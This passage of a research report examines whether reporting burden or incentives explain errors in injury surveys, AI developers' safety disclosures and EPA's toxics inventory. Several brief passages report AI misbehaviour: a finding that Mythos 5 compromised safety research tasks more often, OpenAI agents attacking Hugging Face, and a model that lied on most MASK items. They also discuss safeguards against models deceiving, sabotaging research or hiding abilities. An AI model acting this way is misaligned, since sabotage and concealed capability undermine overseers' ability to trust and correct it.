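| Self-interest | A construction company decided that an injury was not work-related, although the worker qualified for compensation |

The groups of reasons overlap. An employee who left out an injury because they "just missed" it may have been confused, rushed or unwilling to report it. The article does not report how common each reason was, because the researchers wanted to find as many reasons as possible and stopped recruiting when they heard no new ones.

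The self-interest example is also ambiguous, because OSHA lets employers decide whether an injury is related to work. But ten of the twelve claims employers disputed in this way came from construction, where companies often must disclose their injury rates when bidding for contracts. Rappin and colleagues think employers who make a special effort to justify an omission are probably trying to protect contracts, bonuses or prizes.

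The interviews probably missed some of the worst behaviour. The interviewers worked for the state department that also enforces workplace safety, and although they promised confidentiality, few people would admit to hiding injuries. One person did give Phipps and Moore a secondhand account, having heard representatives of other companies discuss at conferences how they altered their logs to meet performance goals. Another 67 employers refused to take part, most often because they were too busy, so the study may also have underestimated the effect of workload.

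### How many employers kept the log

The Washington studies mostly involved employers with at least 50 workers. *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey* (Rogers, 2020) gives national estimates based on interviews with 1,852 private workplaces that had answered the 2013 survey. All of them had to keep a log for that year. An estimated 43% did, 44% did not, and the rest did not know whether they had. Only 41% of small workplaces kept one, compared with 85% of large ones.

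The missing logs may have caused fewer omissions than these figures suggest. A small shop where nobody got hurt can correctly report zero injuries without a log. But an employer with several injuries and no log has to rely on memory or on records kept for other purposes. When answering the survey, 43% of employers used workers' compensation records, which follow different rules from OSHA's.

Many employers also didn't know how to classify an injury. Rogers reports that when interviewers described one just like the warehouse worker's, with two days away and ten of restricted work, only 29% of employers classified it correctly. 28% knew to count calendar days away, while 55% counted scheduled shifts. Counting shifts would make an injury appear milder if, for example, a part-time worker stayed home for a week but missed only two shifts.

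Like the shortcuts people take with filter questions, these mistakes make the workplace look safer even if the recordkeeper doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

Experience might help, but in 51% of workplaces, the person who completed the survey was doing so for the first time.

### Whether a shorter form would have recovered the missing injuries

Cutting the survey from 24 minutes to 12 would probably have recovered few of the omitted injuries, because it would not have corrected the logs. Rappin and colleagues traced 103 omissions to mistakes in the log or the survey, and in 78 of these the log was already wrong.

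The Bureau already shortens the task for some employers with many injuries by asking them to describe only the cases from certain dates, which limits the number to about fifteen. These employers reported an estimated 89% of eligible claims, compared with 66% for employers that had to describe every case. The shorter task may not be the reason, because these employers also tended to be larger, and large employers generally reported more of their claims.

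When Wuellner and colleagues adjusted for size, industry and type of injury, the result reversed, and claims at employers with the shorter task were 16% more likely to be missing. Wuellner and Bonauto interviewed seven employers with this instruction, and all seven had left out claims they should have reported. The Bureau had reduced the amount of writing but given employers another rule to follow, and these employers may have misunderstood which dates to cover. Alternatively, they may have had different injury dates in their own records.

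Simplifying the rules might work better. An employer that logs every injury involving a medical visit has fewer decisions to make and may miss fewer serious cases. But its log will also include many injuries that don't meet OSHA's definition, which makes it hard to compare with the logs of employers that follow the rules. Only 18 of the employers Wuellner and Bonauto studied did this, too few to show that the practice itself improved their reports.

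Wuellner and colleagues suggest collecting the data every quarter so that employers become more familiar with the rules, though they did not test this. Quarterly collection would mean more reporting, but it could help a recordkeeper who would otherwise have to reconstruct a January accident the following winter.

These findings fit the burden view only if burden means the difficulty of finding and classifying information, which Willimack and Nichols also considered more important than length. The findings give some support to the view that incentives matter more, because employers left out more injuries when low numbers helped somebody's career. Employers can also have little incentive to be accurate even when they have no reason to lie. Wuellner and Bonauto write that the survey has little consequence for most employers, so some answer with whatever information is convenient.

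The evidence also gives some support for asking employers for detailed reports. Researchers could find the missing injuries because the survey asks for names and dates. If it asked only for totals, an employer that left out two serious injuries and wrongly added two minor ones would appear to have reported perfectly.

Nobody has established which cause matters most. After almost a decade of research, the Bureau of Labor Statistics confirmed that its survey missed cases but could not determine the leading cause, as it reports in *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*. Among the omissions that employers explained, many more came from confusion and poor records than from admitted self-interest, but interviews are much better at uncovering confusion than dishonesty.

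### Injuries are easier to count than AI risks

A work injury happens to a particular person, and the law defines which injuries employers must record. Even so, fewer than a third of employers correctly classified an injury like the warehouse worker's. An AI developer has to answer vaguer questions, such as whether its model would give a skilled attacker substantial help, and careful experts can honestly disagree about the answers. Confusion could cause more errors in AI reports than in injury logs, and outsiders would find it harder to prove an answer wrong.

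*An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) notes that Washington employers reported fractures and other obvious injuries more completely than sprains or gradual illnesses. AI developers may likewise report a model's attack on another company's computers more reliably than a slow increase in what their staff let a model do unsupervised, because the attack has a date and a victim. When a model misbehaves in a private test, no injured worker or doctor files a claim that researchers could later compare with the developer's report.

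Leading AI developers also have far more staff and money than most of the employers in the survey. In Washington, workplaces with at least 1,000 employees reported an estimated 86% of eligible claims, compared with 63% for those with fewer than 50. In construction, however, claims at workplaces with fewer than 50 employees were about half as likely to be missing as claims at those with 250 or more. Wuellner and colleagues suggest that workers at small companies may file claims only for relatively severe injuries, which employers are more likely to report.

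An employer faces no penalty for getting the injury survey wrong, whereas a large AI developer risks a fine in California for a false statement about catastrophic risk. That risk gives the developer more reason to be careful, but the developer may also have far more to lose from an accurate report than an employer does from reporting one more injury.

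## What errors appear in AI developers' safety reports

Researchers found the missing injuries in Washington because the state held a second set of records. AI developers usually hold the only records of their own tests, so researchers have mostly studied whether outsiders can check developers' claims, rather than whether those claims are true. They have found many vague claims and omissions. Proven falsehoods are rare, and much of the more direct evidence comes from disputes in which the developer denies wrongdoing.

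### The first answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire

The original Hiroshima questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and no page limit. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the 24 submissions that had arrived by late November 2025. They also collected 110 survey responses from people who work on AI, and interviewed some who had designed the form or worked for major developers.

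The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list page counts with a median of 17.5, less than half a page per question. Microsoft wrote 60 pages, OpenAI 30, Google 28 and Anthropic 10. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, filed 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

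About a third of the submissions referred back to the organisation's earlier answers, which suggests the form was redundant in places. A cross-reference leaves the organisation with only one description to keep correct, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

Links are riskier because the linked page can change after the report is submitted. About a third of the submissions used links extensively, and some companies linked to an outside page instead of answering the question. If a company links to its safety page in April and rewrites that page in September, anyone who later follows the link will read the new text and may not realise that it has changed. Bogen and colleagues therefore advise companies to answer inside the form, even if they have to copy and paste. The copied text will also go out of date, but readers will at least know what the company reported in April.

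In interviews that the University of Tokyo's EMA Lab held with 11 companies, many of the people who had filled in the form said that the intent of some questions was unclear. They didn't know how much detail to give or whether to describe a particular model or the whole company. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused more on its models. A company that describes its general testing policy and one that describes a single test may both be accurate, but a reader can't tell from their answers which tests more thoroughly.

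Some of the Tokyo interviewees mostly rearranged information their companies had already published, while others had to collect new data. Several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate their departments. Some participants suggested a word or page limit because long reports were hard to read. The interviewees were discussing answers they had written themselves, and the OECD does not assess what companies submit, so neither source can show how many of the answers were wrong.

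Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", and companies tended to reply, for example, that they had a privacy policy, without explaining how they protected data. Most organisations also failed to separate measures they had adopted from those they were planning or trying out. If a company writes "we monitor our models for misuse", an outsider can't tell whether it has monitored every conversation since January or only plans to start next spring, which would make the statement false.

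More surprisingly, some of the companies best able to answer gave less detail. Several developers of large general-purpose models relied heavily on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may "paradoxically" disclose less detail when a form leaves room for interpretation. A lack of staff is unlikely to explain this, since these companies can afford more staff than almost any other respondent. But they also have more published documents to link to, so a reader who follows the links in Anthropic's ten pages may find more information than one who reads TELUS Digital's 43 pages.

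Many smaller developers described their technical tests in detail but wrote little about who in the company was responsible for managing risk, perhaps because they had few formal procedures to describe. Some also used the reporting form to promote themselves.

### What AI suppliers tell local governments

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that want to sell AI systems to its members to complete a "FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

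The suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned full marks for this. But 21 reported no performance results, although the form asks for them, and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier that gave a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Without knowing what the test contained, a city can't tell whether the system would answer nine in ten of its own residents' questions correctly. Another supplier answered the performance question by saying its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which may be true but doesn't measure errors in those reports.

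On training data, 22 suppliers received the lowest mark. One wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

In the interviews, suppliers gave two reasons for leaving things out. Some didn't want to disclose their methods because a competitor could obtain the answers through a public records request. Others didn't have the information. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 has never seen the data OpenAI trained it on, so it couldn't describe that data even if the form were redesigned.

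Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that legal risk, competition, uncertainty about interpretation and limited incentives shaped what suppliers were willing to share. They do not list the form's length as a factor, but at 23 questions it was not especially long. The suppliers are also an imperfect comparison for large developers. None of those interviewed had more than 200 employees, and a company that trains its own model can't claim that it doesn't know what data it used. But large developers have at least as much reason as these suppliers to protect their methods.

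### How many claims outsiders can check

Two audits looked at individual claims. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, scored each on six points, and found that outsiders could directly verify 21% of them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it.

*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule) scored a larger sample of 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

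The two audits used different standards and samples, so the difference between 21% and 38.1% doesn't mean that one group of developers was more open than the other. A claim can be well supported even if an outsider couldn't repeat the test. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so its model cards are not necessarily typical of large developers, and the HELM reports come from outside testers.

Neither figure is an error rate. Chaudhury's 21% is about 13 claims, which leaves 48 that outsiders couldn't directly verify. Even if all 13 were true, anywhere from zero to 79% of the total could be false.

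Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports on openness from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.86, and the lowest scores, 0.22, went to reports from Mistral and DeepSeek. Twelve reports gave some information about the testers' expertise, but only three described the testers' background, so readers usually couldn't judge whether the testers had a reason to favour the developer.

Google DeepMind's four documents scored 0.56, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.44. The best and the worst both date from December 2024, so the company's reports can differ widely even when they come out at about the same time. The best was a paper on Gemini 1.5, a flagship model, and the worst was a model card for Gemma 2, a smaller model that anyone can download. The company may have put more work into reporting on its main product.

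### Reports on biological and chemical tests

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each biological or chemical test in the reports against STREAM, a checklist they had helped write, and invited the companies to dispute the scores.

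Together, the three reports fully or partly covered 16 of the 23 checklist items, but the description of any single test covered far fewer. The best-described test covered 11 of the 20 applicable items in the o3 report, 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report, and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

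One accurately reported result was misleading because it could make OpenAI's o3 seem no better at virology than the older o1. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which it had to pick one correct answer to each question, and it scored 59%, the same as o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The first version may have been too easy to show the difference.

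OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder version only after the o3 report came out. So the problem was probably that OpenAI didn't yet know how much the format mattered. The company could have avoided it by running both versions, which would have required more testing, but not by filling in the report more carefully.

Google DeepMind's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models on six tests, but it left out scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added these, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. Even so, readers get a very different impression of the risk if they learn that a model is as good as human experts rather than only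 that it is better than the last model.

Anthropic's report included the results of a private test of "bioweapons knowledge" but no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack. The test also had only 33 questions. If a model scores around 50% on a test of that size, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so a new model would have to score much higher before readers could conclude that it was more dangerous.

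Reed and colleagues think developers could fix some of the gaps easily, for instance by copying the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the test. Workload is therefore a weak excuse for those gaps, but it remains a possible one because companies sometimes test their models under severe time pressure just before release. The researchers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and three reports from 2025 can't show how good the industry's reporting is in late 2026.

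### Company grades and reassuring headlines

Newer assessments cover more companies but provide less information about accuracy. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, and the other six received a D+ or lower.

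The institute also sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more evidence and was itself one of the 37 indicators. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, so a company could raise its grade with an unnoticed false statement.

The Index itself contains a small error. Its summary gives the number of companies as nine, but the next sentence refers to "the eight companies" and then lists nine names. Mistral has no grade from the previous edition, so somebody probably reused a sentence written when there were eight companies and forgot to update the number. The institute had nothing to gain from this mistake, which is the kind that people who worry about repetitive reporting would expect.

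A more serious complaint is that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic had used internal methods and more computing power than most people can afford. The Norwegian institute Simula reported this in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

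The card also included a finding from Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers objected that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, though they did not accuse it of hiding the finding. They called the quiet reporting the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did. Somebody who read only the headline would get a false idea of the model's safety, even though an auditor who checked each sentence separately might find nothing wrong.

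By comparing Anthropic's cards with earlier ones, Simula's researchers also noticed that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen test questions during training. They found similar weaknesses in OpenAI's and Google's cards, but thought Anthropic gave more information than either about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'.

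Companies can also be selective about which risks they mention. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Companies may find it more embarrassing to admit that they could lose control of a model, but they have also had longer to get used to discussing discrimination, which is already illegal in many settings. The study leaves out several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

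### The dispute over OpenAI's framework

Audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks come closer to testing the accuracy of their disclosures. A framework consists partly of promises, and if a company breaks one without changing the framework, its published account of its behavior is wrong.

The best-known dispute, from February 2026, is over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had committed in its *Preparedness Framework* to "show externally" that its safeguards were sufficient. In the introduction to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity risk and "activating the associated safeguards". It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

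The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, points to a less reassuring passage on page 29. According to the group's Brittney Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI acknowledged there that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group also argued that it was hard to rule out that the new model could work alone for long periods, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

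OpenAI had explained in the system card why it thought the framework didn't require these safeguards for a model that couldn't work alone for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the test results for this ability. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

The two sides therefore disagree about what the framework means and what the model can do. If OpenAI is right on both, the introduction is accurate. If the framework required the extra safeguards, the phrase "activating the associated safeguards" gave readers a false impression, which the explanation some 20 pages later only partly corrected. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. That seems fair, since a company that reinterprets a rule when it becomes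 inconvenient will struggle to persuade outsiders that the rule always had that meaning.

Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording clear. No independent body settles such disputes before a release. California's attorney general could take the matter to court, but in February the office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Other promises in dispute

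The Midas Project makes similar allegations against other developers. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater for models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do.

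The case against Google depends more on inference. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether the company had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

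A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher thinks Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along. If so, the spokesperson's first answer was false. But the timing alone doesn't prove that Deep Think used the new model, and longer reasoning can raise a score without a change to the underlying model.

Anthropic has a detailed but voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much less detailed, with levels of risk but no binding measures to reduce them. The two documents don't necessarily contradict each other, but someone who reads the detailed policy may assume that Anthropic is legally required to follow it.

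In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his statement is unusually direct testimony that a strict rule can give a developer a motive to underestimate its models' capabilities.

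Gallagher works for one of the parties to these disputes, and the companies might describe them differently. The companies' lawyers still have good reason to take contradictions seriously. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that others may now compare every report the state laws require with what the company tells investors, customers and the public, and that differences could lead to lawsuits. A company could respond by checking its facts more carefully, or by making every document equally vague, which would remove the contradictions without improving accuracy.

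### Late and missing reports

Outsiders can prove lateness more easily than inaccuracy, because they need only the deadline and the publication date. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. It did not produce a more complete one until August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

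Many of the training data summaries required in the EU seem to be missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 public summaries as of 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The researchers thought another 20 models should have had one, not counting models with a 2027 deadline. If their preliminary count is right, about a third of the summaries due had not appeared. These summaries cover training data rather than safety tests, but the missing ones show that developers don't always publish a report when the law requires it.

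Even a prompt report can reach the public after someone else has reported the incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform announced the break-in on 16 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it days later, the broadcaster KQED reported. OpenAI needed time to investigate, and a hasty account might have contained more errors, but in the meantime Hugging Face's users did not know who had attacked it.

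### What probably caused the failures

The table sorts the main findings by their most likely cause. "Missing knowledge" means the company lacked the information it needed to give a better answer.

| Kind of failure | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No result | 21 of 39 suppliers gave no performance figures | Incentive, or missing knowledge |
| Answers that readers can't compare | Some Hiroshima answers covered one model, others the whole company | Unclear question |
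| Plans mixed with current practice | Most Hiroshima submissions | Unclear question, perhaps incentive |
| Link instead of an answer | Some Hiroshima submissions | Burden or incentive |
| Accurate score from an unsuitable test | o3 appeared no better than o1 at virology | Missing knowledge |
| Missing comparison | Gemini 2.5 Pro's report left out human experts' scores | Burden or incentive |
| Bad news beneath a reassuring headline | Mythos 5's effect on safety research | Incentive |
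| Apparent conflict with the company's own framework | GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 | Incentive, helped by unclear wording |
| Late report | xAI's framework | Burden or incentive |
| Outdated sentence | "Eight companies" in the *AI Safety Index* | Burden |

These explanations are judgements, since only the studies of the Hiroshima questionnaire and the FactSheets included interviews with people who had filled in the forms. Reporting burden is the clearest explanation only for the outdated sentence, and that sentence came from a watchdog group, not an AI developer.

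In one respect, the pattern fits the view that incentives matter more than reporting burden. Companies were most open about harmless subjects, such as what a product was for, and least open about training data, test results and safety. But the subjects they disclosed least are also harder to write about. A developer can say in one sentence that a chatbot answers questions about parking permits, but may need several days to describe properly how often it gets them wrong. Lack of time and a wish for secrecy could therefore lead to the same omissions.

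The audits would also miss many of the errors that reporting burden is supposed to cause. If an employee copies the virology score from the wrong row, the report still contains a specific number and a confident explanation. That error could pass all three audits, because Chaudhury and Mahule judged whether a claim came with enough information or evidence, and Reed and colleagues judged whether a report included the right details. Someone would have to compare the report with the developer's own test logs to catch it.

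### What nobody has tested about length

None of these studies varied a form's length to see whether AI developers made more mistakes on the longer version. The Hiroshima submissions differ greatly in length, but all the organisations answered the same 39 questions. Neither Bogen and colleagues nor the EMA Lab checked whether Microsoft's 60 pages contained more errors than Anthropic's 10.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates how a document's length affects the chance of catching a false claim. A simulated auditor randomly checks a few of 10 to 80 factual claims, up to five of which are false or unsupported. If one claim is false and the auditor checks five, the chance of finding it is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%, in a document with 10 claims, but only 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%, in one with 80.

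The result is less discouraging if the number of false claims grows with the document's length. If one claim in ten is false at any length, the longer document contains eight false claims. An auditor who checks five claims then has about a 42% chance of finding at least one, not much lower than the 50% for the short document. Extra length therefore hides a single deliberate falsehood better than it hides general carelessness. But the researchers set the number of false claims in advance, so the simulation can't show whether people who write longer reports make more mistakes.

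Kuehnert and colleagues call for research on whether different ways of asking companies for disclosures lead to better ones. They suggest examining whether the EU's legal duties encourage or discourage openness, and how companies respond to a New York City law that specifies how they must measure bias in automated hiring tools. Either study could help explain why companies omit information, but researchers would need access to the companies' records to find out whether they also report false information.

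## Whether shorter or better organised forms improve accuracy

An agency can reduce reporting burden by asking for less information or by making the same information easier to report. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both with its Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that factories and other facilities release.

### The Toxics Release Inventory's short form

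Congress passed the law behind the inventory in 1986, two years after a leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Facilities that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report on it every year, using one of two forms. On Form R, the detailed one, they state how many pounds of the chemical they released into the air, water and land, and how many they recycled or treated. On the two-page Form A, they name the chemical but give no quantities.

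Before December 2006, a facility could use Form A for a chemical only if it released no more than 500 pounds of it a year. EPA then raised the limit to 2,000 pounds for most chemicals. It also allowed Form A for some chemicals that persist in the environment, such as lead and mercury, if the facility released none and handled only small amounts as waste.

Three senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the change. According to GAO's *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), EPA expected facilities to save 9.1 hours on each ordinary chemical and 15.5 hours on each persistent one. The total saving was 3% of the hours that facilities spent on the inventory, and it was worth about $6 million a year.

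In exchange, the public could lose 22,200 detailed forms, or 28% of the total, and 3,565 facilities could stop reporting any quantities at all. One of these facilities, a petroleum storage terminal in Los Angeles County, had reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene, and could have switched to Form A for all 13. These figures are upper limits, because facilities had used Form A for only 54% of the reports that qualified under the old rule.

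EPA considered the loss small because the missing forms covered less than 1% of the pounds released nationwide. But people mostly want to know about the plants near their homes, and GAO estimated that residents of 64 counties could lose the details of every release in their county.

The short form also made individual figures less accurate. EPA entered each Form A in its database as the midpoint of the permitted range, and that midpoint rose from 250 pounds to 1,000. A plant that released 100 pounds and one that released 1,900 would both appear as 1,000. If the first plant's releases then rose to 800 pounds, the database would show no change. Each figure could be wrong by up to 1,000 pounds even if the plant had reported correctly.

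The shorter Form A saved facilities less time than its length might suggest. By official estimates, reporting an ordinary chemical took 29.6 hours on Form R and 20.5 hours on Form A. Most of the work remained because a facility still had to work out how much it had released to know whether it could use Form A.

Even those estimates were doubtful. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had urged EPA to reduce the burden, raised several of EPA's estimates of how long the forms took. It raised the estimate for ordinary chemicals from 14.5 hours to 25.2, relying on a 1998 survey of 18 respondents, although EPA had more recent data. An engineering analysis for EPA put the time at about seven hours. If that analysis was right, the rule would have saved about a quarter less time than EPA claimed. OMB objected that GAO had left out necessary context.

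EPA had already introduced software called TRI-ME, which uses a series of questions to determine whether a facility has to report, gives guidance on each field and checks the form for errors before submission. EPA estimated that the software reduced the hours spent on certain reporting tasks by 15%, which GAO valued at roughly twice the saving from the short form. The public lost no information, and EPA officials thought the data had probably become better and more timely.

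EPA rejected GAO's recommendation to study the costs and benefits of the short form further. It said it had done all the necessary analysis, and that the new limits gave facilities a reason to pollute less so they could qualify for Form A. GAO thought EPA had not supported this claim.

Congress cancelled the rule in March 2009. EPA restored the old limits the next month and estimated in its notice (Federal Register, 2009) that facilities would have to complete 13,708 more detailed forms a year, which would take about 140,000 hours and cost $7.4 million, or about $540 a form. EPA also acknowledged that the short form could have removed all the detailed release figures for 557 zip codes.

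GAO and EPA counted hours and missing information, but they did not measure whether facilities filled in their remaining detailed forms more carefully, as the burden view would predict. Of the 6,620 facilities that could use the short form more often, more than half could use it for everything, so only about 3,000 would have had any detailed forms left to improve.

### The revised Hiroshima questionnaire

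The OECD revised the Hiroshima questionnaire in May 2026, mainly to make it easier to answer. Everyone received the same 39 questions in the first version. The new one distinguishes between companies that train models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that use the results, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The new form also explicitly covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

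A tick-box makes omissions easier to interpret. If a company writes three paragraphs about security and doesn't mention its agents, readers can't tell whether it has no controls on them or forgot to describe them. If the form includes the question "Do you assess the risks of your agents?", the company has to answer yes or no.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* examines 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026, 26 of them from organisations that build or use agents. Twenty of these 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools and data that an agent can reach. One of the eight, a very small company, checks what each tool "could do without human action".

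These counts would have been harder to produce from 31 free-form essays, but they show only what organisations say they do. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, and the 18 organisations that didn't describe a whole-system assessment may have carried one out without mentioning it.

People in the surveys about shoes and coats had a reason to say "no", but companies filling in this form may be tempted to say "yes". In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, explanations for yes-or-no answers were optional, so a company could tick "yes" and look responsible without writing anything more. If the final form also leaves explanations optional, wrong answers will probably be "yes" more often than "no".

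Companies could also still claim policies without explaining them, or mix plans with current practice, as Bogen and colleagues found them doing in the first version. Better boxes would be "in use since (date)", "planned" and "no", with a required example for anything in use. An outsider could then ask to see a policy that a company said it had been using since, for example, March.

We can't tell from the 31 reports whether the new form produces more accurate answers. The OECD designed it to attract smaller companies, so differences from the first round may reflect a change in who answered. A more informative test would compare the answers of companies that completed both versions and check a sample from each version against the companies' records.

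### One source for several reports

Other changes could make reports more accurate without removing any questions. A developer could keep each fact in one place and use it in every report, leaving fewer copies to go out of date. California and New York allow some of this by accepting a system card as the transparency report. EPA went further by dropping questions it could answer from its other databases and filling in some fields with information facilities had given its other programmes. GAO credits such measures with reducing the time, cost and complexity of reporting.

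Reuse works less well when the questions only look alike. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, written by two CeSIA staff, reports that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire, matched the EU requirements at least partly. Another 34% of the questions shared a subject with the EU rules but matched them less closely. An employee who reuses an answer for one of these could easily give a true statement that answers a different question.

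Removing confidential data can cause another error. Unlike the EU's Model Reports, Hiroshima answers are public, and the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential data. An employee reusing the virology results might therefore delete the account of how testers switched off the model's refusals. If the employee also deletes the score of 60, the public version will contain only the score of 5.

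If the single source is wrong, every report will contain the same mistake. A developer could reduce this risk by storing each score with its model version, test conditions and date, and by having someone check the score against the original log before anyone reuses it.

### Answers carried over from the last report

A form can also open with the previous quarter's answers filled in. This prevents typing errors and saves staff from looking up facts that rarely change, but staff may fail to update an answer that should have changed.

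Whether pre-filling a form with last quarter's answers reduces errors depends on how many answers have changed. Suppose a form has 40 answers, four of which have changed. An employee who looks up and retypes all 40 gets 2% wrong, an average of 0.8 errors. If the old answers are filled in, the employee overlooks 30% of the changes, leaving an average of 1.2 answers out of date. These rates are invented, but with them pre-filling is better if one or two answers have changed and worse if three or more have. Out-of-date answers are also more serious than random typing errors, because a regulator usually asks every quarter to learn what has changed.

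It makes sense to pre-fill some fields, such as the ownership and contact details in New York's disclosure statement, and to leave others blank, such as the number of employees who can use a model without its refusals. For that number, the form could show last quarter's answer only after the person filling it in has entered a new one. If the number has jumped, say from 20 to 200, the form could include a question about the reason. It should not label the new figure an error, because someone in a hurry may then change it back.

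### Questions that appear only when they apply

Electronic forms can hide irrelevant questions. This should reduce the careless answers people give when they have to write "not applicable" repeatedly.

A wrong answer at the start of a form can hide later questions that the company should answer. A company that adapts another company's model but also trains a small one of its own might call itself an application developer and never see the questions about training. Employers who had to describe only the injuries from certain dates may have made a similar mistake. A form should therefore let companies choose more than one role and list the sections it has hidden, so that someone can notice a mistake.

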